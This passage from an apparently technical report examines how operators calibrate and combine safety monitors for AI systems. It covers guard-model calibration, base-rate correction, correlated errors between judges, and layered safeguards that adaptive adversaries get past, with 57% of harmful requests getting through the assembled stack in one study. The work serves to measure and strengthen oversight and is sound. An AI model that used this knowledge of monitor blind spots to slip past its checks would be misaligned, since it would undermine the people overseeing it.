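The probability falls from 91% to 47% if the monitors share just one false alarm in ten. The 9% figure is correct only if their false alarms overlap almost completely or the monitors are identical. For any overlap in between, assuming independence overcounts the evidence, as certainty factors did, and averaging undercounts it. A third monitor with a score of 9% widens the gap, because assuming independence then gives 99.9% while the average stays at 9%.

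The 17% would also be right if one monitor gave a 9% chance of a biological threat, the other gave a 9% chance of a cyberattack, and the two dangers were independent. It would then be the chance of at least one of them.

Taking the maximum loses even more information than taking the average. The maximum is 9% whether both monitors give an exchange 9% or only one does. If the monitors are independent, the exchange has a 91% chance of being harmful in the first case and about a 1% chance in the second.

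Undercounting does less harm than it appears from these numbers if the operator chooses the threshold by counting errors. With two calibrated monitors and equal weights, averaging the logits puts cases in the same order as adding independent evidence, but on a different scale. In this example, blocking every exchange with an average above about 3% blocks the same exchanges as a 50% threshold under independence. The ratio of the weights determines the order of the cases, and their sum affects only the probability read from the result.

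This works only if every case gets the same number of scores. If one monitor fails to respond and the system averages the remaining scores, a single score of 9% is above the 3% threshold. The system then blocks an exchange with a 9% chance of being harmful, just as it would block one with a 91% chance.

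## Whether a single classifier's score can be read as a probability

The last example assumed that both scores of 9% were calibrated. Guard models are usually overconfident, with scores closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy justifies. An operator can correct this using labelled cases, but the corrected score can be read as a probability only for traffic similar to those cases, and only under the definition of harm used to label them.

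### Measuring calibration

Suppose an evaluator runs a monitor on 100 labelled cases, 40 of them harmful, and the monitor gives only three different scores.

| Score | Cases | Harmful cases | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the score, so a calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. Here the two low-score points lie above the diagonal and the high-score point lies below it, as expected from an overconfident monitor.

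The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap weighted by the number of cases, which here is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.12.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where 1 stands for harmful and 0 for harmless. A harmless case with a score of 0.90 adds 0.81 to the total, and a harmful one adds 0.01. The monitor's Brier score is 0.187. Replacing each score with its observed share of harmful cases would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.168, because the scores wouldn't fully separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

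A low ECE doesn't make a monitor useful. One that gives every case a score of 0.40 has an ECE of zero on this test set, though its Brier score is 0.24. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had general-purpose language models judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

Researchers also compute ECE in two ways, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Some compare the stated probability of harm with the observed share of harmful cases. Others, including Hu, compare the model's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy, so they treat a score of 0.05 as 95% confidence in "safe".

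### Overconfidence in guard models

*Safety Reconstructed* reports calibration for 13 guard models on seven datasets, none of which supplied training data for the LLaDA-Guard model it evaluates. The table shows five of them. Like AUROC, AUPRC measures ranking, and it equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Guard model | AUPRC | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.138 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
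| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.109 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.088 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.095 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.72 | 0.161 | 0.04 to 0.36 |

Qwen3Guard ranked cases better than Llama Guard 3 but was less well calibrated. ECE differences between datasets are larger than most of those between models, so a guard's average ECE is a poor guide to its calibration on new traffic.

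Average gaps can also hide very confident mistakes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is more sensitive to these mistakes because it averages −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a harmful case, −ln(q) is 4.6 if the model scores it 0.01 and 9.2 if the model scores it 0.0001. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, about 0.13, but their NLLs were 1.69 and 0.50. A model that always answered 0.5 would get 0.69, so a small number of extreme scores probably caused most of Llama Guard 4's high NLL.

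Such mistakes also occur on harmless text. In one test with 113 harmless prompts, each containing two phrases typical of attacks, WildGuard wrongly flagged only one, with 99.4% confidence.

Unlike the other guards, LLaDA-Guard scores a text by hiding parts of it and measuring how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods estimates a log-likelihood ratio. *Safety Reconstructed* attributes LLaDA-Guard's better calibration to this method. That is plausible, but the paper compares LLaDA-Guard with the same model used as an ordinary guard only on classification performance, so the training data or the underlying model may also have contributed.

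Hu used temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, to test how much of the overconfidence came from the scale of the scores. Across six general-purpose models, the best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at T = 2.7 and 0.62 at T = 9.0. Temperature scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order of the cases by confidence.

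### Rewording the prompt

When a judge has no safety training, its score also depends on how the operator words the question. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that read both images and text. They worded the same safety question in 15 ways, keeping the task and the two possible labels the same, and used the probability that the first word of the answer would be "unsafe" as the score.

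The scores for a given input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. An input that gets 0.7 with one wording could easily get 0.4 with another. Paraphrasing caused most of this variation, even when the permitted answer format stayed the same. The models also made more mistakes on inputs whose scores varied more.

A typical single prompt's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. On all 14 combinations of model and dataset, the prompt with the median negative log-likelihood (NLL) had a worse NLL than a constant answer of 0.5.

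Averaging the 15 scores, which requires no labels, gave a lower NLL than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations and a lower ECE in 10. The NLL of an average is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than the average NLL of the individual prompts, but beating the best prompt is an empirical result. Averaging three prompts typically gave about 60% of the improvement.

The average was still a weak probability estimate. On the second dataset, it beat always predicting the first dataset's base rate for only two of the seven models. Averaging reduces overconfidence by pulling extreme scores towards the middle, but an operator still needs labels to find out what share of cases with a score of 0.7 are harmful.

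### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A calibration map converts a monitor's score into a probability. To fit one, an operator needs scores and correct labels for cases that the monitor did not train on.

Platt scaling assumes that the true log-odds are a straight-line function of the monitor's logit z:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

1. Run the monitor on the labelled cases and record each logit.
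2. Find the values of a and b that give the lowest NLL on those cases.
3. Apply the formula with these values to every new score.

The slope a stretches or compresses the scale, and b shifts it towards "safe" or "unsafe". Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Because Platt scaling fits only two numbers, a few hundred labelled cases can be enough if both classes are well represented. If the true relationship isn't a straight line, more labelled cases will not fix the resulting error.

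Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. Suppose eight cases, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1.

1. Start with each label as the estimate for its own score.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average. The third and fourth cases become 0.5. The sixth and seventh also become 0.5.
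3. Repeat until the estimates never fall. The fifth case, at 1, is still above the merged pair after it, so all three become 0.67.

The result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. The final estimate of 1 comes from a single harmful case. A new case gets the estimate for its part of the score range. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs many more labels than Platt scaling, especially near the threshold.

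Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order of the cases, while isotonic regression can create ties. Neither method can fix a monitor that ranks cases badly.

Weng and colleagues used cross-validation on 8,109 labelled images from UnsafeBench to choose among these maps for each model. They then tested the fitted maps on other UnsafeBench images and, without refitting, on HoliSafe-Bench, where the label depends on an image and a question together. The figures are averages over the seven models.

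| Score | UnsafeBench ECE | UnsafeBench NLL | HoliSafe-Bench ECE | HoliSafe-Bench NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts, no calibration | 0.109 | 0.624 | 0.163 | 0.743 |
| One chosen prompt, calibrated | 0.042 | 0.546 | 0.133 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated | 0.049 | 0.566 | 0.097 | 0.651 |

On familiar data, a single calibrated prompt did better than the calibrated average and used a fifteenth of the queries. On the second dataset the average did better, but both had lost much of their calibration. The chosen prompt's negative log-likelihood was 0.680, barely better than the 0.685 from guessing the same probability every time. Even with calibrated scores, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on UnsafeBench produced 17% to 20% on HoliSafe-Bench.

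### Errors that cancel

A monitor can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every group in that average. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) show in *Regime-Conditional Verification* how this happens when the same calibration map is used for both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. They use a probe on a guard's activations to estimate the probability that the guard's verdict is correct.

Suppose the probe gives 1,000 verdicts the same score. 900 of them are "safe", and 98% of those are correct. The other 100 are "unsafe", and 60% of those are correct. A single map can assign only one probability to that score, and the best choice is the overall accuracy, 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 94%. This is 4 percentage points too low for the "safe" verdicts and 34 too high for the "unsafe" ones. The error for each kind of verdict is the other kind's share multiplied by the difference in accuracy, so the less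 common kind gets the larger error.

Training separate probes, rather than fitting separate maps, worked best in the experiments. For the Beaver classifier on one dataset, agreement with the operator's policy after correction was 86.7% with one probe and one map, 88.9% with one probe and separate maps, and 92.0% with separate probes and a shared map. Adding separate maps to separate probes gave no further gain there, and it changed average agreement across six combinations of classifier and dataset by less than 0.03 percentage points. Separate probes probably helped because wrongly passed cases show different signs from wrongly blocked ones, and a calibration map cannot add a signal that the probe has missed.

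The overall ECE was a poor guide to these differences. It stayed between 0.010 and 0.018 in every version.

Topics can hide errors in the same way. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within each of several overlapping groups. The algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest error, replaces that score with the observed frequency, and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

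They tested this on 4,680 held-out cases from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Correcting the scores by topic cut the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107. In the worst topic, the average squared gap fell from 0.552 to 0.068, which means the typical gap fell from 74 percentage points to 26. The safety test did not include ordinary calibration without topics, so it's unclear how much the topics helped. In a related test on whether a model's answers to exam questions were correct, ordinary calibration gave about nine tenths of the improvement in the Brier score.

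Scores calibrated within each topic were still too high for some answers and too low for others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. Among answers about computer security with a score between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76% and the accuracy was 75%. But the accuracy was 50% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 91% for the rest. An operator can always divide the cases further, but each new group needs enough labelled cases of its own.

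### Correcting for the base rate

A calibration map also depends on the base rate of the data it was fitted on. Fedorova and colleagues fitted topic corrections on a trivia dataset where the model answered 21% of questions correctly, then applied them to exam questions where it answered 83% correctly. The Brier score worsened from 0.233 without correction to 0.432 with it.

Safety datasets often contain far more harm than real traffic. LLaDA-Guard's training data, for example, are half unsafe, and the formula that turns its score into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common. If a score is calibrated at one base rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability at another:

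logit(new probability) = logit(score) − logit(old base rate) + logit(new base rate)

If a classifier calibrated on half harmful data gives a score of 0.9 in traffic where one case in 1,000 is harmful, the probability of harm is about 0.9%. In logits, the score is 2.20, the calibration base rate is 0 and the traffic base rate is −6.91, so the corrected score is 2.20 − 0 − 6.91 = −4.71. Subtracting the calibration base rate from the score leaves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures a change in belief rather than a final belief, so the operator can combine it with other evidence.

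| Score calibrated on half harmful data | Probability if 1 in 10 is harmful | If 1 in 100 is harmful | If 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

When harm is rare, the calculated chance of harm depends on small differences between scores near 1. A change from 0.99 to 0.999 could alter the ECE by at most 0.009, but in the last column it raises the chance of harm from 9% to 50%. A guard with a good ECE on a balanced benchmark may therefore give probabilities wrong by a factor of five or more in deployment.

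Overconfidence makes this worse. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B needed a temperature of about 6.2 to correct its scores, which turns a raw score of 0.999 into 0.75. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the corrected score gives a 0.3% probability of harm, while the raw score would have given 50%.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful cases has changed. Within both the harmful and the harmless cases, each score must be as common in the new traffic as it was in the calibration data. This assumption can fail for the Gemini monitor that Kramár and colleagues tested, because it flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts. If one in 1,000 cases is harmful, an alarm means a 0.65% chance of harm when all the harmless traffic consists of security questions, and a 23% chance when it consists of ordinary coding prompts. An operator who calibrated on the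 security questions would greatly underestimate the chance that an alarm in ordinary traffic signals harm. Attackers can also break the assumption for harmful cases by changing their methods.

Calibrating directly on real traffic avoids the correction but requires many more labels. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample the size of the UnsafeBench training set would contain about eight harmful cases. Calibrating on a set with extra harmful cases takes fewer labels, but the operator must then estimate the real base rate separately. If that estimate is ten times too high, the calculated odds of harm will also be ten times too high.

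### What the score is a probability of

Suppose a user asks how to poison someone and the assistant refuses. One monitor gives a 95% probability that the request violates policy, and another gives a 2% probability that the answer does. A judge rates the potential harm 9 out of 10, and a fourth monitor gives a 60% probability of malicious intent. All four could be right, but their average would not be the probability of anything because each score measures something different.

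Monitors can use the same name for their output but detect different things. In the seven benchmarks that Hu combined, the items labelled "unsafe" include harmful requests, harmful answers, immoral actions and toxic statements about groups. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items in the comparison. Some of those misses are correct under its narrower policy, and recalibrating its score would not enable it to detect the other harms.

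A score's meaning also depends on when the monitor makes its prediction. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads the first few steps of an answer and predicts whether the finished answer will be unsafe. For training targets, they had the answering model complete each partial answer 16 times and recorded the share of completions that another model judged unsafe. A score of 0.8 can therefore be correct even when the text so far contains nothing harmful. A monitor that checks only the existing text should give the same case a low score.

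A monitor may also measure something other than its stated target. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a test in which guards had to judge only the answer. Researchers paired the same safe answers with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard flagged the answers 42 percentage points more often when the prompts were unsafe, compared with 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard's score for an answer therefore depends partly on the prompt.

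Before merging scores, an operator has to define one event whose probability every score will estimate, such as "this finished answer violates our written policy". The definition should also say who decides doubtful cases. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model to label cases under their policy, so their probabilities are of disagreement with that model's labels, which matched human labels about 92% to 93% of the time.

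A monitor built for another target can still provide evidence about the chosen event. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains no harmful details. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had no training on this rule, and on one dataset their recall for it was about 12 points lower than for the rules they were trained on. Probes trained on labels for the full policy narrowed the gap to 1.8 points.

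The same approach works for scores that aren't on a probability scale. If a judge gives a severity rating of 7 to 30% of answers that violate the policy and 2% of answers that don't, a 7 has a likelihood ratio of 15 in favor of a violation. The operator can use that ratio without knowing how much worse a 7 is than a 6.

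## How often monitors make the same mistakes

An operator who has turned every monitor's score into a likelihood ratio still can't safely multiply the ratios, because doing so assumes conditional independence, as MYCIN's builders also did. A simple test, in principle, is to run two monitors on the same labelled cases and count how often both are wrong. Several research groups published such counts in 2026, and they mostly found that language models share errors far more often than independence predicts, even when the models come from different companies.

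### The joint error rate

Write p₁ and p₂ for two monitors' error rates within one class of cases, either the harmful ones or the harmless ones. The share of those cases on which both monitors err is

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the error correlation. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the monitors err on exactly the same cases. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. Give each monitor a 1 when it errs and a 0 when it is right. The covariance of the two indicators is P(both err) − p₁p₂, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ.

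The error rates limit how much the errors can overlap:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both err) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two monitors can't err together more often than the better one errs. There is also a lower limit on how often they err together, but it matters only for very poor monitors. If two monitors each miss 60% of harmful cases, both must miss the same case at least 20% of the time. Unequal error rates also keep ρ, the correlation between the monitors' errors, below 1. If one monitor misses 1% of harmful cases and the other misses 50%, ρ cannot exceed 0.10, even if the weaker monitor misses everything that the stronger one misses. A low correlation between a strong monitor and a weak one is therefore only weak evidence that the weak one catches what the strong one misses.

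In the example from the start of the report, one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and each of two monitors catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows how strongly two alarms indicate harm if the monitors' errors are equally correlated on harmful and harmless exchanges.

| Error correlation | Both miss a harmful exchange | Both flag a harmless exchange | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Probability of harm |
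|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.010% | 8,100 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.020% | 4,075 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% | 751 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% | 208 | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 90 | 0.9% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second alarm raises the probability of harm only from 0.9% to 2%. The increase is this small almost entirely because of shared false alarms. If the errors correlated at 0.4 only among harmful exchanges, the probability would be 46%, and if they correlated only among harmless ones, it would be 2%. When errors are rare, the correlation term is much larger than p₁p₂, the joint error rate that independence predicts. False alarms are rarer than misses here, so the same correlation makes joint false alarms about 41 times as common as independence predicts, but joint misses only about 5 times as common.

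An operator can therefore also spot correlated errors before labelling anything, by counting the exchanges on which both monitors raise an alarm. In a million exchanges, there would be about 181 of these if the monitors' errors were independent and about 4,100 if the correlation were 0.4. Most published measurements, however, are of shared misses, which show how much harm gets past a stack of monitors but not how likely an exchange is to be harmful when two monitors flag it.

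### Why separately built systems fail together

Two monitors may make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on the same examples, so both learned the same wrong labels or had no examples of the same topic. They may also lack the same information. If two judges read only the text of a command, both will miss a harm that depends on the contents of the file it opens. In both cases the errors have a shared source, as with the Chernobyl news reports that all came from one interview. But monitors with nothing in common can also fail together, because some cases are hard for every monitor.

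Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote, an approach called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled each version as a random draw from all the programs that developers might have written. Let θ be the probability that such a program fails on a given input. Two versions fail independently on that input, so both fail with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

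P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in this model even programs written by completely separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Two monitors can make the same mistakes even if they share no data or design, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 10% of harmful cases are hard to detect, and each monitor misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, with independent errors within each group. Each monitor then misses 10% of all harmful cases, and both miss 3.25%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.25.

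Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If none of the cases in the second monitor's hard tenth are hard for the first, both monitors miss only 0.75% of harmful cases, which is less than if their misses were independent. Using different methods can therefore reduce shared misses more than separate development does, provided that different cases are hard for each method.

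*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

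Versions from different universities shared failures too. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, two of them can be on the same side of the third or on opposite sides. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder, or that testing removes occasional individual slips and leaves the misconceptions that many people share. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

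In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

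### Common-cause failures

In safety engineering, a common-cause failure is an event that disables several protections at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) lists common-cause failures among the reasons a particle accelerator's safety cannot be reduced to independent limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure.

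The standard measure of the problem is the beta factor, which Yang describes as the conditional probability that a common cause also disables the other channels. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If the beta factor is 0.1, a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, so both fail together about once in 10,000 demands. In the simplest version of the model, adding a third channel hardly helps, because the common cause disables it too.

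When two monitors have the same low error rate, the beta factor is close to the correlation between their errors. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.4, when one monitor flags a harmless exchange, the other also flags it 41% of the time.

Testing cannot easily rule out a common cause of failure when the claimed failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. The same difficulty applies to more modest reliability claims. In one of Yang's datasets, none of 129 harmful actions was missed by both the rule layer and a judge, but this result is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to about 2%.

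Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the argument to methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all of them fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but still 0.1 if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not measure how often several techniques would fail at once.

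### How much two monitors add up to

Yang's study measures shared mistakes most directly for monitors of AI agents. It covers 560 proposed actions that a monitor should block. The two judges mentioned at the start of the report each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.43.

Pairing a judge with a different kind of monitor worked much better. Yang also tested a rule layer, which checks for 174 text patterns without using a language model. It missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than either judge. But only seven actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and one of the judges, almost exactly the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

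To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

For the two judges this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge it is about 2.1, just above 2 because they shared slightly fewer misses than expected. The figure can mislead when monitors have very unequal miss rates, because it can be well above 1 even if their misses overlap completely.

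The results also depend on how the evaluator treats a request for human review. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Counting them as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, all of which had favored that judge. Under this stricter definition, every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rule layer paired with any judge was worth between 1.9 and 2.1.

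Yang repeated the test with the judges fixed to particular model versions. Individual miss rates changed a great deal, but the gap between the judge pairs and the rule pairs remained. One judge missed 95 harmful actions in the main test, while an older version of the same model missed 21 in the repeat. On another team's set of risky shell commands, however, every monitor missed most cases, and the rule pairs fell about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

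Yang does not claim to have shown that rules and judges are independent. The study set in advance how close to zero the association had to be for a pair to count as independent, and no pair passed the main test. For one pair, the 90% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10, where 1 means no association. The evidence that judges share misses with each other is much stronger than the evidence that rules and judges do not.

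A panel of judges can be measured in votes instead of layers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral about the second. This has nothing to do with safety, but it has an unusually rich answer key, because 100 people had labelled each pair. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

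effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

The panel's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that average correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The first five judges alone were equivalent to 90% of the independent votes that all nine provided.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. When the nine actual judges all agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. An operator who treats a unanimous verdict as near-certain would therefore make the same kind of mistake as someone who treats an inflated certainty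 factor as proof.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli counts the majority label as correct even when the human annotators were split, so judges who all prefer the minority reading are all marked wrong. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

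Effective votes and effective layers measure different things, so they aren't interchangeable. For the pair in the worked example, with a correlation of 0.4, Kohli's formula gives 1.43 votes. Yang's formula gives 1.34 layers against misses but only 1.20 against false alarms, because it accounts for the greater damage the same correlation does when errors are rare.

### Mixing model families and reading activations

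Using judges from different developers did surprisingly little to reduce shared errors in these studies. In Kohli's panel, error correlations averaged about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93. Yang added a DeepSeek judge to a panel of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The new judge's misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as misses overlapped between judges from the same company.

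Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models classify statements as true or false, and measured how often two models classified the same false statement as true. They obtained each model's classification both from its text output and from a linear probe on its activations.

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, yet the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was small because, under the joint-error formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. The share for individual pairs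 ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing which families two models come from does little to predict how that pair will perform.

Code may be an exception. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs from the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models' failures overlap less with those of other models. It is therefore better to measure the overlap on the task in question than to assume a general figure.

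Gorbett and colleagues found that probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of text outputs, even though two models can reach the same answer through different internal representations. When they adjusted the outputs to accept as many statements as the probes did, a pair of outputs both accepted a false statement 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a pair of probes. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The part due to independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

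This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a probe and an external classifier complement each other. Gorbett and colleagues paired probes with probes and text outputs with text outputs, whereas Anthropic's system pairs one of each. The statements in their study were also mostly about facts and language, not harm.

The same study offers some evidence on the effect of shared training data. Gorbett and colleagues had trained both probes in each pair on the same set of statements, so they retrained them on separate halves of that set. The correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not change for the other. Sharing examples therefore explained only a small part of the correlation between the probes, though the experiment could not remove whatever the underlying models had learned in common.

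Checking for contradictions can find some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. Depending on the dataset, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the adjusted text outputs. For the probes, it exposed 48% to 77% on a set of simple true-or-false statements, but only 5% to 39% on the three other datasets. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and two models trained to avoid contradictions will mostly make errors of that kind.

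### When an adversary chooses the cases

All of these measurements use a fixed set of cases. Real attackers look for inputs that get past the monitors, which can change both the monitors' error rates and how much their errors overlap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around an open-weight model, using 100 harmful requests and adversaries that adapted to each safeguard. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes and two filters on the text of the prompt.

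Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The adversary also tended to succeed on the same requests when there were no safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same adversary repeatedly against the unprotected model, the successes of any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that baseline, so the correlations are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

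These correlations also didn't compare safeguards on the same prompts, because the adversary adapted to each safeguard separately. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on a shared set of 800 adversarial prompts, one probe and one text filter had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Without an unprotected model for comparison, the correlation would not have shown the reason.

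The guard model was by far the best layer in one test, where only 3% of attempts got past it, compared with 74% when there were no safeguards. Against a second kind of adversary it barely helped, as 19% of attempts got past it, compared with 22% when there were no safeguards. Yang's figures don't include an adaptive adversary, so a pair that is worth two layers on Yang's cases may be worth much less against someone looking for actions that both layers miss.

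Testing safeguards one at a time also made the whole stack look stronger than it was. When the adversary attacked each of the six safeguards other than the guard model separately, 47% of requests got past all six. When it attacked the assembled stack, 57% got through. The strongest single safeguard of the six let 65% through, so combining them still helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

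False alarms overlapped too. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards caused refusals that together covered 60% of a set of harmless requests. If the refusals had been independent, they would have covered 81%. This overlap is useful because each extra safeguard blocks fewer additional harmless requests. But when the safeguards ran together, the system refused 83%, because some of them changed the prompt or the answer in ways that affected the others. Such interactions cannot be predicted from the error correlation between separate monitors.

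### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

If two monitors miss the same cases because they are the same kind of monitor, one that works differently could catch those cases. If the cases are hard for every monitor, adding another won't help much, and the operator may need a human reviewer or better information.

The three attempts to separate these explanations produced widely different results. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards on their main model and 34% on a second one. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

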